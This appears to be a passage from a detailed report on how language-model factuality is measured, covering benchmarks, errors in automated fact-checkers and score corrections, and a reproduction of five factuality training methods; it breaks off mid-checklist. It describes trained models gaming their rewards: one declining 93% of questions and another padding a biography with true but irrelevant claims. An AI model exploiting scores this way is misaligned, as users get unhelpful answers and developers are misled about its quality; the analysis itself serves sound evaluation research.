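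The latest leading result Google has announced for this test predates that change. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI also warns that Qwen3-Max-Instruct may have been trained on the questions, so its score may partly reflect memorised answers.

The main result of **AA-Omniscience** is a net score from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Before Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

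These two models reached almost the same score in different ways. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly (67 − 43) and left about 9% without a full answer. GPT-6 Astra led despite slightly lower accuracy because it made fewer mistakes. It was outside the top three for accuracy, so it was right on at most about 65% of the questions and wrong on at most about 21%.

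The test has since moved to version 1.1. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and that two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model can have a low rate while answering very few questions correctly. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

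Models also decline to answer for safety reasons, which complicates all these scores. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how two testers handled this in their general benchmarks. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, about 8% of the total, as Fable's own. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

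Vals AI's first score describes what a customer receives, and its second describes what Fable 5 does by itself. Both are useful, but neither measures what Fable 5 knows, because it may refuse on safety grounds to answer questions it could answer correctly. If the older model answered half of those 8% correctly, the two scores would differ by 4 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models in a ranking.

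**Full Fact.** People judge the answers in this benchmark. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. The charity promises to publish the results in full.

The first report, planned for mid-October 2026, covers ten weeks of daily questions to leading chatbots. The topics range from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many answers were accurate, and on the more sensitive civic questions none repeated the central misinformation. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

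A checker that judges claims one by one could easily miss the second fault. "Voters need photo ID" may be true for one election in one nation and false for another, and the error is failing to say which election the claim applies to. Human annotators who know the subject are more likely to notice the omission.

Asking the same questions every day also shows whether a model's answers change between right and wrong, which a single run can't do. But the roughly 1,540 answers each chatbot gives over ten weeks are to only 22 questions, so a chatbot that happens to be weak on two of them would look much less accurate than it is in general. The findings are therefore better evidence of particular faults than of which chatbot is most accurate overall.

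### The same three models in a different order

In late 2025, FACTS and AA-Omniscience ranked three models differently, even on plain accuracy, which treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. The first column of results gives the FACTS score for questions answered from memory.

| Model | FACTS, December 2025 | Order on FACTS | Order on AA-Omniscience, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1 | 3 |
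| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 3 | 2 |

The 95% margins on the FACTS scores are about 2 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain Gemini's lead there. The choice of questions is a more likely reason, since a model can easily be better at one kind than another. The FACTS questions reflect what many users ask about and have answers in Wikipedia, while Jackson and colleagues drew theirs from academic and industry sources on topics of economic importance.

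Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to build the FACTS test by proposing the original answers, using web search, and it grades the models' responses. Three people checked each question and answer, and Cheng and colleagues found that a mixed panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking. Biased grading is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but the choice of questions may still have favoured Gemini, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those for which Gemini's answer had a supporting Wikipedia page.

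Abstention can't account for the whole disagreement either. Anthropic led on AA-Omniscience's net score at launch because its models gave few wrong answers, but it wouldn't lead if the FACTS questions were scored the same way. Claude 4.1 Opus, its best model by that measure, would score −4, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 would each score about 25. A developer choosing between these models would do better to use the test whose questions most resemble their users' questions, then pick the score whose penalty for wrong answers fits the harm those answers would do.

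## How a checker's mistakes change a model's score

Different checkers can give the same answers very different scores. In FacTool-QA, people judged 177 of the 233 claims in ChatGPT's answers true, so ChatGPT should score 76%. Factcheck-GPT marks 156 true claims and 21 false ones as true, which also adds up to 177, so it gives ChatGPT the same 76%. FacTool marks 104 true claims and 9 false ones as true and gives it 48%.

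Factcheck-GPT's errors cancel out here only because about 76% of the claims are true. With the same recalls, it would report 84% for a model whose claims are 92% true and 63% for a model whose claims are 50% true, reducing the gap between them from 42 points to 21.

### Correcting the reported share

The claims a checker passes are the true claims it recognises plus the false claims it misses:

reported share = true share × recall on true claims + (1 − true share) × (1 − recall on false claims)

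Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

reported share = true share × (recall on true claims + recall on false claims − 1) + 1 − recall on false claims

and solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (reported share + recall on false claims − 1) ÷ (recall on true claims + recall on false claims − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, which ranks checkers in the same order as balanced accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the formula to language models that grade other models.

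FacTool's recalls on FacTool-QA were 0.588 on true claims and 0.839 on false ones, so the formula gives

(0.485 + 0.839 − 1) ÷ (0.588 + 0.839 − 1) = 0.324 ÷ 0.427 ≈ 76%.

This is circular, because the recalls come from the same human labels as the 76%. It checks the arithmetic but doesn't show that the correction works on new answers.

Someone scoring unlabelled answers would have to take the recalls from elsewhere. On FELM-WK, FacTool's recalls were 0.62 and 0.54, which give

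(0.485 + 0.54 − 1) ÷ (0.62 + 0.54 − 1) = 0.025 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 16%.

The corrected score is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 48%. FacTool caught 84% of the false claims in FacTool-QA but only 54% of those in FELM-WK, so using the 54% figure makes the formula count far too many of the passed claims as false. Correcting Factcheck-GPT's score with its own FELM-WK recalls would lower it from 76% to 64%, although it needed no correction.

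Correcting a score with recalls measured on a different set of answers can produce impossible results. The share of claims a checker passes can't exceed its recall on true claims, unless it passes false claims more often than true ones. FacTool's recalls on FacTool-QA put that limit at 59%. But when Wang and colleagues ran FacTool on new answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2, it passed between 89% and 94% of the claims. The formula would correct 89% to a true share of about 170%.

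FacTool must have correctly identified a much larger share of the true claims in those answers than in its test. This time it extracted the claims itself instead of being given them, and the claims may also have been easier to confirm. The labels used to correct a model's score should therefore come from that model's answers to the questions being scored, with the checker set up in the same way.

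### What a small denominator does

Even with suitable labels, the formula magnifies random error, because it divides any error in the reported share by the denominator. The recalls are also estimates. If s_R, s_T and s_F are the standard errors of the reported share, the recall on true claims and the recall on false claims, and θ is the true share, the standard error of the corrected score is roughly

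√(s_R² + θ²s_T² + (1 − θ)²s_F²) ÷ J.

The table applies this to 1,000 new claims, 76% of them true. The calculation assumes that the claims are independent and that the recalls measured on the labelled dataset also hold for the new claims, with the dataset's size as the only source of uncertainty about those recalls.

| Checker, and where its recalls come from | Denominator J | Effect of a 1-point error in the reported share | 95% margin |
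|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-GPT, FacTool-QA | 0.51 | 2.0 points | ±11 points |
| FacTool, FacTool-QA | 0.43 | 2.3 points | ±16 points |
| FacTool, FELM-WK | 0.16 | 6.3 points | ±32 points |

FELM-WK has more than twice as many labels as FacTool-QA, but its margin for FacTool is twice as wide because the denominator is so small. When most claims are true, θ² in the formula is much larger than (1 − θ)², so uncertainty about recall on true claims usually widens the margin more than uncertainty about recall on false ones.

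If the 233 labelled claims are a random sample from the model being scored, a tester could report the share that people judged true without using the checker. The margin of error would be about 5.5 points, half the margin of the corrected score with Factcheck-GPT and 1,000 extra claims. The correction is therefore useful mainly when the labels come from somewhere else, but that is also when the recalls it uses are least reliable.

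Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also tests a method called PPI++ that starts from the human labels and uses the checker only to refine them:

estimate = human share + λ × (reported share on new claims − reported share on labelled claims)

Here λ is a weight chosen to keep the estimate's random error small. A poor checker gets a weight near zero, so the estimate stays close to the human share. In the example above, Factcheck-GPT's verdicts on the 1,000 extra claims would narrow the margin of error from 5.5 to about 4.9 points, as much as labelling about 60 more claims by hand would. This gain is modest, and a more accurate checker would save more labelling.

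The correction works better with an accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether 65,704 pairs of items from different peer reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the correction's denominator was 0.84. To get confidence intervals, the researchers resampled whole papers and redrew both recalls 10,000 times. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the same error rates across all the pairs.

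### Comparing two models

If a checker has the same recalls on two models, the reported gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by J. With its recalls on FacTool-QA, FacTool would shrink a 10-point gap to about 4 points but keep the order. A tester who only wants a ranking might therefore skip the correction or use one set of recalls for both models. Both shortcuts fail if the checker judges one model's answers more accurately than the other's.

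Fiedler shows this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge, Mistral Large, was nearly useless on Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) but better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same recalls widened this false deficit to 33 points. The 95% interval for the corrected deficit was 19 to 49 points, so the wrong result looked statistically significant.

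No method could fully correct for such a weak judge. Using a separate recall for each model gave an estimated gap close to zero, but with an interval of more than 50 points either way. PPI++ gave Gemma a lead of about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true value.

A shared correction can mislead when two models score almost the same, as it did on the mathematics questions. The models were 0.3 points apart, and the measured difference in J between them was small enough to be due to chance. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing recalls, but treats similar values as necessary rather than as proof that sharing is safe.

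Medical statisticians had already found that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner, written for veterinary epidemiologists, that showed this.

### Five verifiers, one set of summaries

Godbole and Jia tested how well verifiers estimate models' error rates when every verifier receives the same claims and documents. They ran GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three smaller models from the MiniCheck series on LLM-AggreFact. They split one of its 11 datasets, RAGTruth, into four parts, which made 14 datasets. Twelve of these contain output from several systems, so the researchers could compare each system's error rate based on human judgments with the rate based on each verifier's judgments.

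The table shows results for one unnamed system's summaries of interviews, except for balanced accuracy, which covers all interview summaries in the dataset. A summary counts as wrong if any of its sentences is unsupported.

| Judged by | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported sentences | Summaries with an unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
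| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 72.1% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 68.4% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same balanced accuracy, but MiniCheck-RoBERTa reports five times as many errors. On this dataset, GPT-4-turbo passed 59% of unsupported sentences and flagged only 4% of supported ones, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa passed 37% and flagged 25%. A model's score depends directly on this difference, which balanced accuracy doesn't show.

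The errors are larger when the checker judges whole summaries instead of single sentences. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the error rate by 13 points for sentences and 30 points for summaries. Missing one error or wrongly flagging one sentence can change the verdict on a whole summary.

A verifier that is lenient on one dataset can be harsh on another. In Llama 2 70B's answers to search queries, people found 3.6% of the claims unsupported, while the five verifiers put the figure between 21% and 32%. GPT-4-turbo, the most lenient verifier on the interview summaries, wrongly flagged 17% of the supported claims in this dataset. At that rate, a model that made no mistakes would appear to get about one claim in six wrong. As models improve, false alarms make up a growing share of the errors a verifier reports.

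Verifiers with similar scores also flag different claims. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the highest average balanced accuracy, about 77% each. On 5 of the 14 datasets, though, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. A developer who uses only one of them to study a model's mistakes could be misled about where the model goes wrong.

Some of these gaps may come from the human labels, which Godbole and Jia assumed were accurate. Seo and colleagues later found wrong and ambiguous labels in examples from the same benchmark. The verifiers are also old, and stronger ones should make fewer mistakes. But a single average could still hide which kind they make.

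### How often verifiers misorder systems

Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on eight datasets, each with at least six systems. For each pair, they tested whether the two error rates differed significantly, first using human labels and then using the verifier's verdicts. They call a pair misordered if only one of the two tests found a significant difference. As the verifier, GPT-4-turbo misordered 26% of pairs on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misordered 20%.

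"Misordered" doesn't mean that the verifier preferred the wrong system. Godbole and Jia write that no verifier reversed a significant difference, but their appendix lists one such reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on the search-query answers. The two best verifiers had none.

False differences can still mislead developers. On the interview summaries, human ratings showed no significant difference within any of the 15 pairs of systems, but GPT-4-turbo's ratings showed significant differences in five pairs. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. All five differences probably involve the system in the table above, which GPT-4-turbo rated 6% unsupported. It rated the other five systems between 11% and 13%, while people rated all six between 19% and 20%. A developer who relied on GPT-4-turbo would think that one system made about half as many errors as the others.

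These percentages come from few systems, many of them similar in quality, so they aren't general error rates for rankings. Ranking is easier when the systems differ more in quality. On one set of long answers, where people judged the systems' error rates to range from 7% to 79%, GPT-4-turbo misordered one pair in 15.

### Writing styles that verifiers penalise

One reason for unequal treatment is that verifiers rely heavily on wording that a claim shares with the document. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appear in the document. All five verifiers tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the document, and they missed many unsupported claims that copied most of its wording. In the summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap.

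A verifier can reverse the ranking of two models if its error rates differ between them. Suppose model A paraphrases and 90% of its claims are supported, while model B copies and 86% of its claims are supported. The verifier wrongly passes 40% of the unsupported claims from both models, but it passes 85% of A's supported claims and 92% of B's. A's reported share of supported claims is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 80.5%, and B's is 0.86 × 0.92 + 0.14 × 0.40 = 84.7%, so B scores about four points higher even though a smaller share of its claims is supported.

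Verifiers that can read only short passages split a long document into chunks and pass a claim if any single chunk supports it, so they may reject a claim that combines facts from distant parts of the document. Godbole and Jia tested this by making Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B read long documents in chunks of about 500 words. On Wikipedia sentences checked against their sources, the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 84% to 63%. Such rejections would lower the score of a model that summarises a whole report more than the score of one that repeats single passages.

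### Which adjustments helped

Godbole and Jia tried to correct the error rates estimated on RAGTruth with the verifier Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. They adjusted the verifier using human labels for one of the six systems, applied it to the other five and measured how far the estimates were from the human figures. They repeated this with each system as the labelled one.

One method used the correction formula and limited the results to between 0% and 100%. The others changed the verifier's threshold for calling a claim supported, either to match the labelled system's true error rate or to maximise balanced accuracy. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

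| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Correction formula | Threshold that matches the error rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search queries | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction formula helped on only one of the four parts. It did worst when the labelled system made very few errors. In GPT-3.5-turbo's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, 0.8% of claims were unsupported, far too few to measure how often the verifier catches them. Using recalls from that system led to an average error of 66 points. With recalls from Llama 2 13B, which had 9.6% unsupported claims, the average error was 1.8 points, lower than without the correction. Godbole and Jia advise against using the system with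 the lowest error rate for the correction.

Matching the error rate worked on all four parts. It makes missed errors and false alarms cancel out on the labelled system, as they do for Factcheck-GPT on FacTool-QA. The other systems were apparently similar enough that much of this balance held for them too, but the method could fail on a much better or worse system. It also doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate. The threshold with the best balanced accuracy made every estimate worse, so a developer may need one threshold for finding errors and another for scoring models.

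These results come from one verifier and one collection of answers. Some verifiers return only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust. Godbole and Jia conclude that a claim such as "system A hallucinates less than system B" requires checking the verifier's verdicts on both systems.

### How OpenAI checks its own grader

OpenAI's validation of the grader in its GPT-5 system card falls short of that standard because it gives only the overall 75% agreement with people, with no recalls and no breakdown by model. The 25% disagreement is much larger than the error rates OpenAI published. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the chart that accompanies the card, shows that the grader found errors in 4.5% of claims by gpt-5-thinking, 9.6% by gpt-5-main, 12.7% by o3 and 12.9% by GPT-4o.

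The validation sample probably contained more flagged or difficult claims than usual, so agreement on ordinary claims could be well above 75%. The grader flagged at most 13% of any model's claims. For it to disagree with people on 25% of claims in an ordinary sample, people would have had to flag at least another 12% that the grader passed. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did.

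A grader that makes many mistakes may still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for each model, but the relative improvements it measures are less reliable. OpenAI says that gpt-5-thinking's error rate is 65% lower than o3's. Suppose the grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones for both models. Correcting for these mistakes would give error rates of 1.9% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.6% for o3, a reduction of 85%. If the grader flagged claims more readily for one model than for the other, the true reduction could instead be smaller than 65%.

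A separate test in the same card used o3 to list the claims in long answers and check them in batches of ten, with web access. o3 found less than a fifth as many errors in gpt-5-thinking's answers as in its own. The 75% agreement figure is for the other grader, and OpenAI gives no such figure for this one. Because o3 was grading its own answers, it may have missed some of its own mistakes, which would make the real gap larger.

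OpenAI has since changed its test. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. They measure whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. If the user was right, the second measure should be easier to grade reliably, because the grader has a specific error to look for. Neither card's section on hallucinations reports how often people agree with the grader.

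OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The selection could also favour newer models. If many of the reported errors came from the model used for comparison, the test includes many questions that model is known to have failed, and a new model of equal quality would probably do better on them.

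## Why results from different papers do not compare, and what to report

OpenAI changed its test between 2025 and 2026, so readers can't compare the error rates in its older and newer system cards. Tests from separate research groups usually differ in more ways, because each group picks its own questions, checker and score. Wang and colleagues built OpenFactCheck partly to address this problem. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues measured the size of the problem in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, their comparison of five training methods.

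### Five methods, five ways to measure success

FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH each train a language model further to make fewer factual errors. FLAME and FactAlign use a fixed collection of answers that a program has ranked or labelled for factuality. The other three have the model write new answers during training and reward the better ones. All five papers reported gains, but no model or test set appears in all of them.

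| Method | Models trained | Main tests | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Llama 2 7B and 70B | Biographies, fact-seeking instructions | FActScore's factual precision |
| FactAlign | Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Mini | LongFact (prompts for long answers), biographies | SAFE's F1@100; FActScore |
| KnowRL | Two 7B reasoning models | SimpleQA in English and Chinese | Accuracy on attempted questions |
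| FactGRPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Six sets of prompts, mostly for long answers | VeriScore's precision and F1@K |
| FAITH | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Four sets of short questions | Precision on questions the model probably knows; a second score credits refusals |

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each result in its original setting. None reproduced in full, though the reasons vary.

In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, FLAME beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, because a judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinarily trained model in 51% of comparisons, but this fell to 38% in the reproduction. Amatya and colleagues had to replace unreleased reward models and a judge that OpenAI had retired, which may explain part of the gap.

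FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without part of the original training data, the score fell by 2.6 points instead.

KnowRL's gain did reproduce, but it is misleading. On 500 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published rise from 1.9% to 4.6%. This accuracy counts only the questions the model attempts, and the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%. The model got 9 of about 449 attempted questions right before training and 2 of 35 afterwards.

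The reward helps to explain this. Its correctness part gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the chance of being right is p, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is more than 1 only when p is above two thirds. A model that knows almost none of the answers does best by declining.

The other two reproductions found much smaller gains than the original papers reported. FactGRPO's paper reported that precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, while Amatya and colleagues measured a rise from 35.8% to 36.9%. They used only about a tenth of the original training, so their result is weak evidence of what the full method can do. The reproduction of FAITH omitted the method's final retrieval stage and gained 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the closest version in the FAITH paper, which also omitted that stage.

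### The same model, questions and judge

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 other fact-seeking instructions (Alpaca-Fact). GPT-4o graded the short answers. VeriScore checked each claim in the long answers against ten web search results.

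No method significantly improved the ordinary scores on any of the four sets. Two methods, FactGRPO and FAITH, made the model considerably less accurate on TruthfulQA. The untrained model answered 41.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 23.1% after training with FactGRPO and 17.0% with FAITH.

Two significant gains appeared on biographies after a language model removed claims irrelevant to the prompt. FAITH's precision was 37%, compared with 28% for the untrained model, but its biographies averaged only three words and 0.4 supported claims. Its F1@20 was 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the untrained model. The most likely reason for the short biographies is that FAITH is trained on question-and-answer sets with very short answers.

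FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. This gain is not an artefact of very short answers, but it is small and depends on the choice of K, which was set to 20, the median number of claims in an earlier group of answers. When Amatya and colleagues recalculated the median with FactGRPO's final run included, K rose to 23 and the gain was no longer significant.

These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they may look. They come from one fairly small model, four English test sets and a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Each method received less training than in its original paper and was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers, but in this comparison the model learned partly from answers by Llama 2 70B. The released FactAlign model did outperform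 the model it was trained from. Still, the comparison shows that the published gains do not predict how these methods would perform on another model under another test.

### How far each choice moves a score

Amatya and colleagues also scored the same answers in different ways. The row on averaging is calculated from their published claim counts.

| Choice | Change | Effect | Effect on the order |
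|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Count only relevant claims as supported | Precision falls 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact | FactGRPO drops from just above the untrained model to just below it on Alpaca-Fact |
| Evidence source | Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision on biographies falls about 20 points | FLAME and FactGRPO move from below the untrained model to above it |
| K | 29 instead of 5 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 | None |
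| Judge | gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of TruthfulQA grades change; the untrained model's accuracy rises from 41.6% to 46.6% | The top two methods swap places |
| Answers with no claims | Leave them out instead of scoring them zero | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% | FAITH moves from last to probably first |
| Averaging | Pool all claims instead of averaging over answers | The untrained model's precision on biographies rises from 35% to 43% | FLAME moves from below the untrained model to above it |

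Excluding FAITH, the best and worst models differed by only 7 points in precision on biographies. Changing only the evidence source moved their scores by about three times as much. It also changed a conclusion. FactGRPO's biographies were significantly more precise than the untrained model's when Wikipedia was the evidence, but a paper that used only web search would have found no improvement.

Wikipedia supported two fifths of the claims that web search supported. VeriScore scores a true claim without evidence the same as a false one, so much of the 20-point drop probably reflects missing evidence.

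K was as low as 5 when the group of models included five versions of FAITH, whose answers were very short. Changing K did not change the order of the models on biographies. The choice of K is therefore a serious problem when comparing F1@K across papers, but a smaller one within a paper that uses the same K throughout.

FAITH's score jumps from 10% to 78%. Neither figure is wrong, but the higher one describes only the answers that contained claims. The two figures imply that these were about 13% of its Alpaca-Fact answers, or about 32 of 248.

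Even repeating the same procedure changes the result. In two runs on the same answers, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In a separate test on LongFact, one model's F1@100 differed by 1.5 points between two evaluations of 64 prompts. That difference is more than half of FactAlign's measured gain.

A dataset can also change while keeping the same name. FactAlign's code uses a version of LongFact that someone regenerated in 2026, which changed the scores of identical models by about 19 points compared with the 2024 version.

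Naming the judge model is not enough to identify the method. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested scoring methods on deliberately altered answers. The design of the method mattered more than the size of the model running it, and several mid-sized open models tracked factual quality better than much larger models that simply graded the answers.

Some judges also fail to return a usable verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ten models judged 293 claims from identical evidence. Five completed every task, while the others failed on up to 22 claims. A judge that failed on 22 claims and was right on 80% of the rest would have an accuracy of 80% if the failures were left out, but 74% if they were counted as errors.

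### Rejected claims that people would accept

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, to check how far they could trust them. They took 50 claims from each of the six models, with equal numbers that VeriScore had accepted and rejected. Both judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims at all.

Where the two agreed with each other, they upheld VeriScore's verdict on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. About a third of the rejected claims did have support in the search results, so the reported precision is probably too low.

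VeriScore accepted 43% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If 97% of those and 35% of the rejected ones really had support, the true share would be about 62% (0.43 × 0.97 + 0.57 × 0.35). This calculation is too rough to correct the score, because the audit mixed claims from several models and two sets of prompts, and left out the 22% of claims on which the two people disagreed. But an error of about 19 points would be larger than any gain in the comparison, and it could differ from model to model.

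### Padding with true but irrelevant claims

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, whether or not it helps answer the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information on him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. The factual part of FactGRPO's reward gave this answer 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

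If an answer has S supported claims out of T, that part of the reward is S ÷ (1 + T). An answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 gets 5 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.45. Adding ten supported claims about something else raises this to 15 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.71. The reward also includes a relevance bonus, but only of up to 0.1. Plain factual precision has the same weakness and would rise from 50% to 75% in this example.

Repetition can also raise a response's score. In one biography, VeriScore double-counted the statement that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader because the second copy had "an" in place of "a". In another, it accepted song titles alone as claims.

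Among the models that wrote full answers, between 178 and 223 of each model's 490 biographies (36% to 46%) included claims that were supported but irrelevant. FactGRPO had the lowest share, so there's no sign that its reward increased padding in this short training run. With a longer run, the model might well learn to pad its answers.

Automatically removing irrelevant claims introduces errors. In the audit, the language model that judged relevance was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Because it also removed relevant claims, the 4-to-15-point drops are upper limits on the effect of padding. A tester should publish the score with and without the filter, along with the number of claims per answer, so readers can see whether a gain depends on the filter.

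### What a common framework can and can't fix

If every paper used a shared toolkit, with the same questions, checker, K and rule for empty answers, most of the effects in the table above would disappear from comparisons. Iqbal and colleagues argue for OpenFactCheck on these grounds, though it scores models with a different metric for each dataset and tests checkers only on their final verdicts.

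Everyone who used the toolkit would also miss the same problems. For example, padding also raises OpenFactCheck's score for free-form answers. Iqbal and colleagues deliberately left irrelevant content out of their error types because they saw it as more a matter of helpfulness. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for false statements in one text, but much riskier for a score that developers try to raise, and riskier still for one they use as a training reward.

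Even on a shared dataset, the choice of score can change which checker ranks first. Usmanova and colleagues ran the winner and runner-up of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition on the competition's data. The winner scored 0.54 to the runner-up's 0.22 on the official score, which also takes account of the evidence found, but the runner-up had the higher verdict accuracy, 71% to 61%. The runner-up's macro-F1 also ranged from 0.70 on scientific claims to 0.31 on climate claims from social media, so results from either dataset alone would have misrepresented its performance.

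Fixed questions also become outdated. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that OpenFactCheck doesn't explicitly account for facts that change over time. Niwa and colleagues compared 14 earlier datasets and found that none recorded the date for which its labels were meant to be correct. Two of these datasets, FELM and Factcheck-Bench, supply claims for OpenFactCheck's test of checkers. Updating the claims would fix this, but old and new scores could not be compared without numbered versions like DeepFact-Bench's.

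### Is OpenFactCheck still in use?

Programmers still maintain the code, but it appears to have few users. When OpenTrain, a company that tracks research code, checked the toolkit on June 18, 2026, the main repository had been updated the day before and had 29 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks. Iqbal's older repository had 32 stars and was archived. In April 2025, a public package index listed 1,482 downloads of the Python library for the previous month. Download counts usually include automated installations, so fewer people than that probably downloaded it.

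None of these figures shows how many developers submit results to the leaderboard. Iqbal and colleagues designed it to let users keep their results off the public list, so the ranking may leave out poor ones. The submitted files also don't identify the model version, the evidence source or the search date, all of which readers need to interpret the ranking.

The five training methods are a small sample of what researchers use. The KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH papers came out in 2026, two years after OpenFactCheck, and none lists OpenFactCheck's question set among its tests. The FactGRPO paper uses a benchmark called "FactBench", but it is by Bayat and colleagues and is unrelated to OpenFactCheck. Amatya and colleagues chose VeriScore for their common test.

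OpenFactCheck's component datasets are more popular than the toolkit itself. For example, researchers have tested FIRE, MAD-Fact and MERMAID on FacTool-QA and Factcheck-Bench. But researchers who use the datasets without the toolkit don't have its fixed rules, so a name such as "FELM-WK" no longer identifies a single set of claims.

The description of OpenFactCheck's test for checkers has also changed. The 2024 papers describe a test on four datasets. The master's thesis *A Unified Agentic Framework for Automated Fact-Checking and Factual Evaluation* (Iqbal, 2025) describes a test on "Factcheck-Bench", a new dataset of more than 1,000 claims, although the original Factcheck-Bench has 678. Published OpenFactCheck results should therefore include the software version and the number of claims.

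### A reporting checklist

Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing relevance-aware scores, claim counts, abstention rates and code that matches the paper. The checklist below adds the other details that changed results in their study. The right-hand column shows the entries for their comparison of FactGRPO with the untrained model on biographies.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; 400 steps of reward training on added weights; one run |
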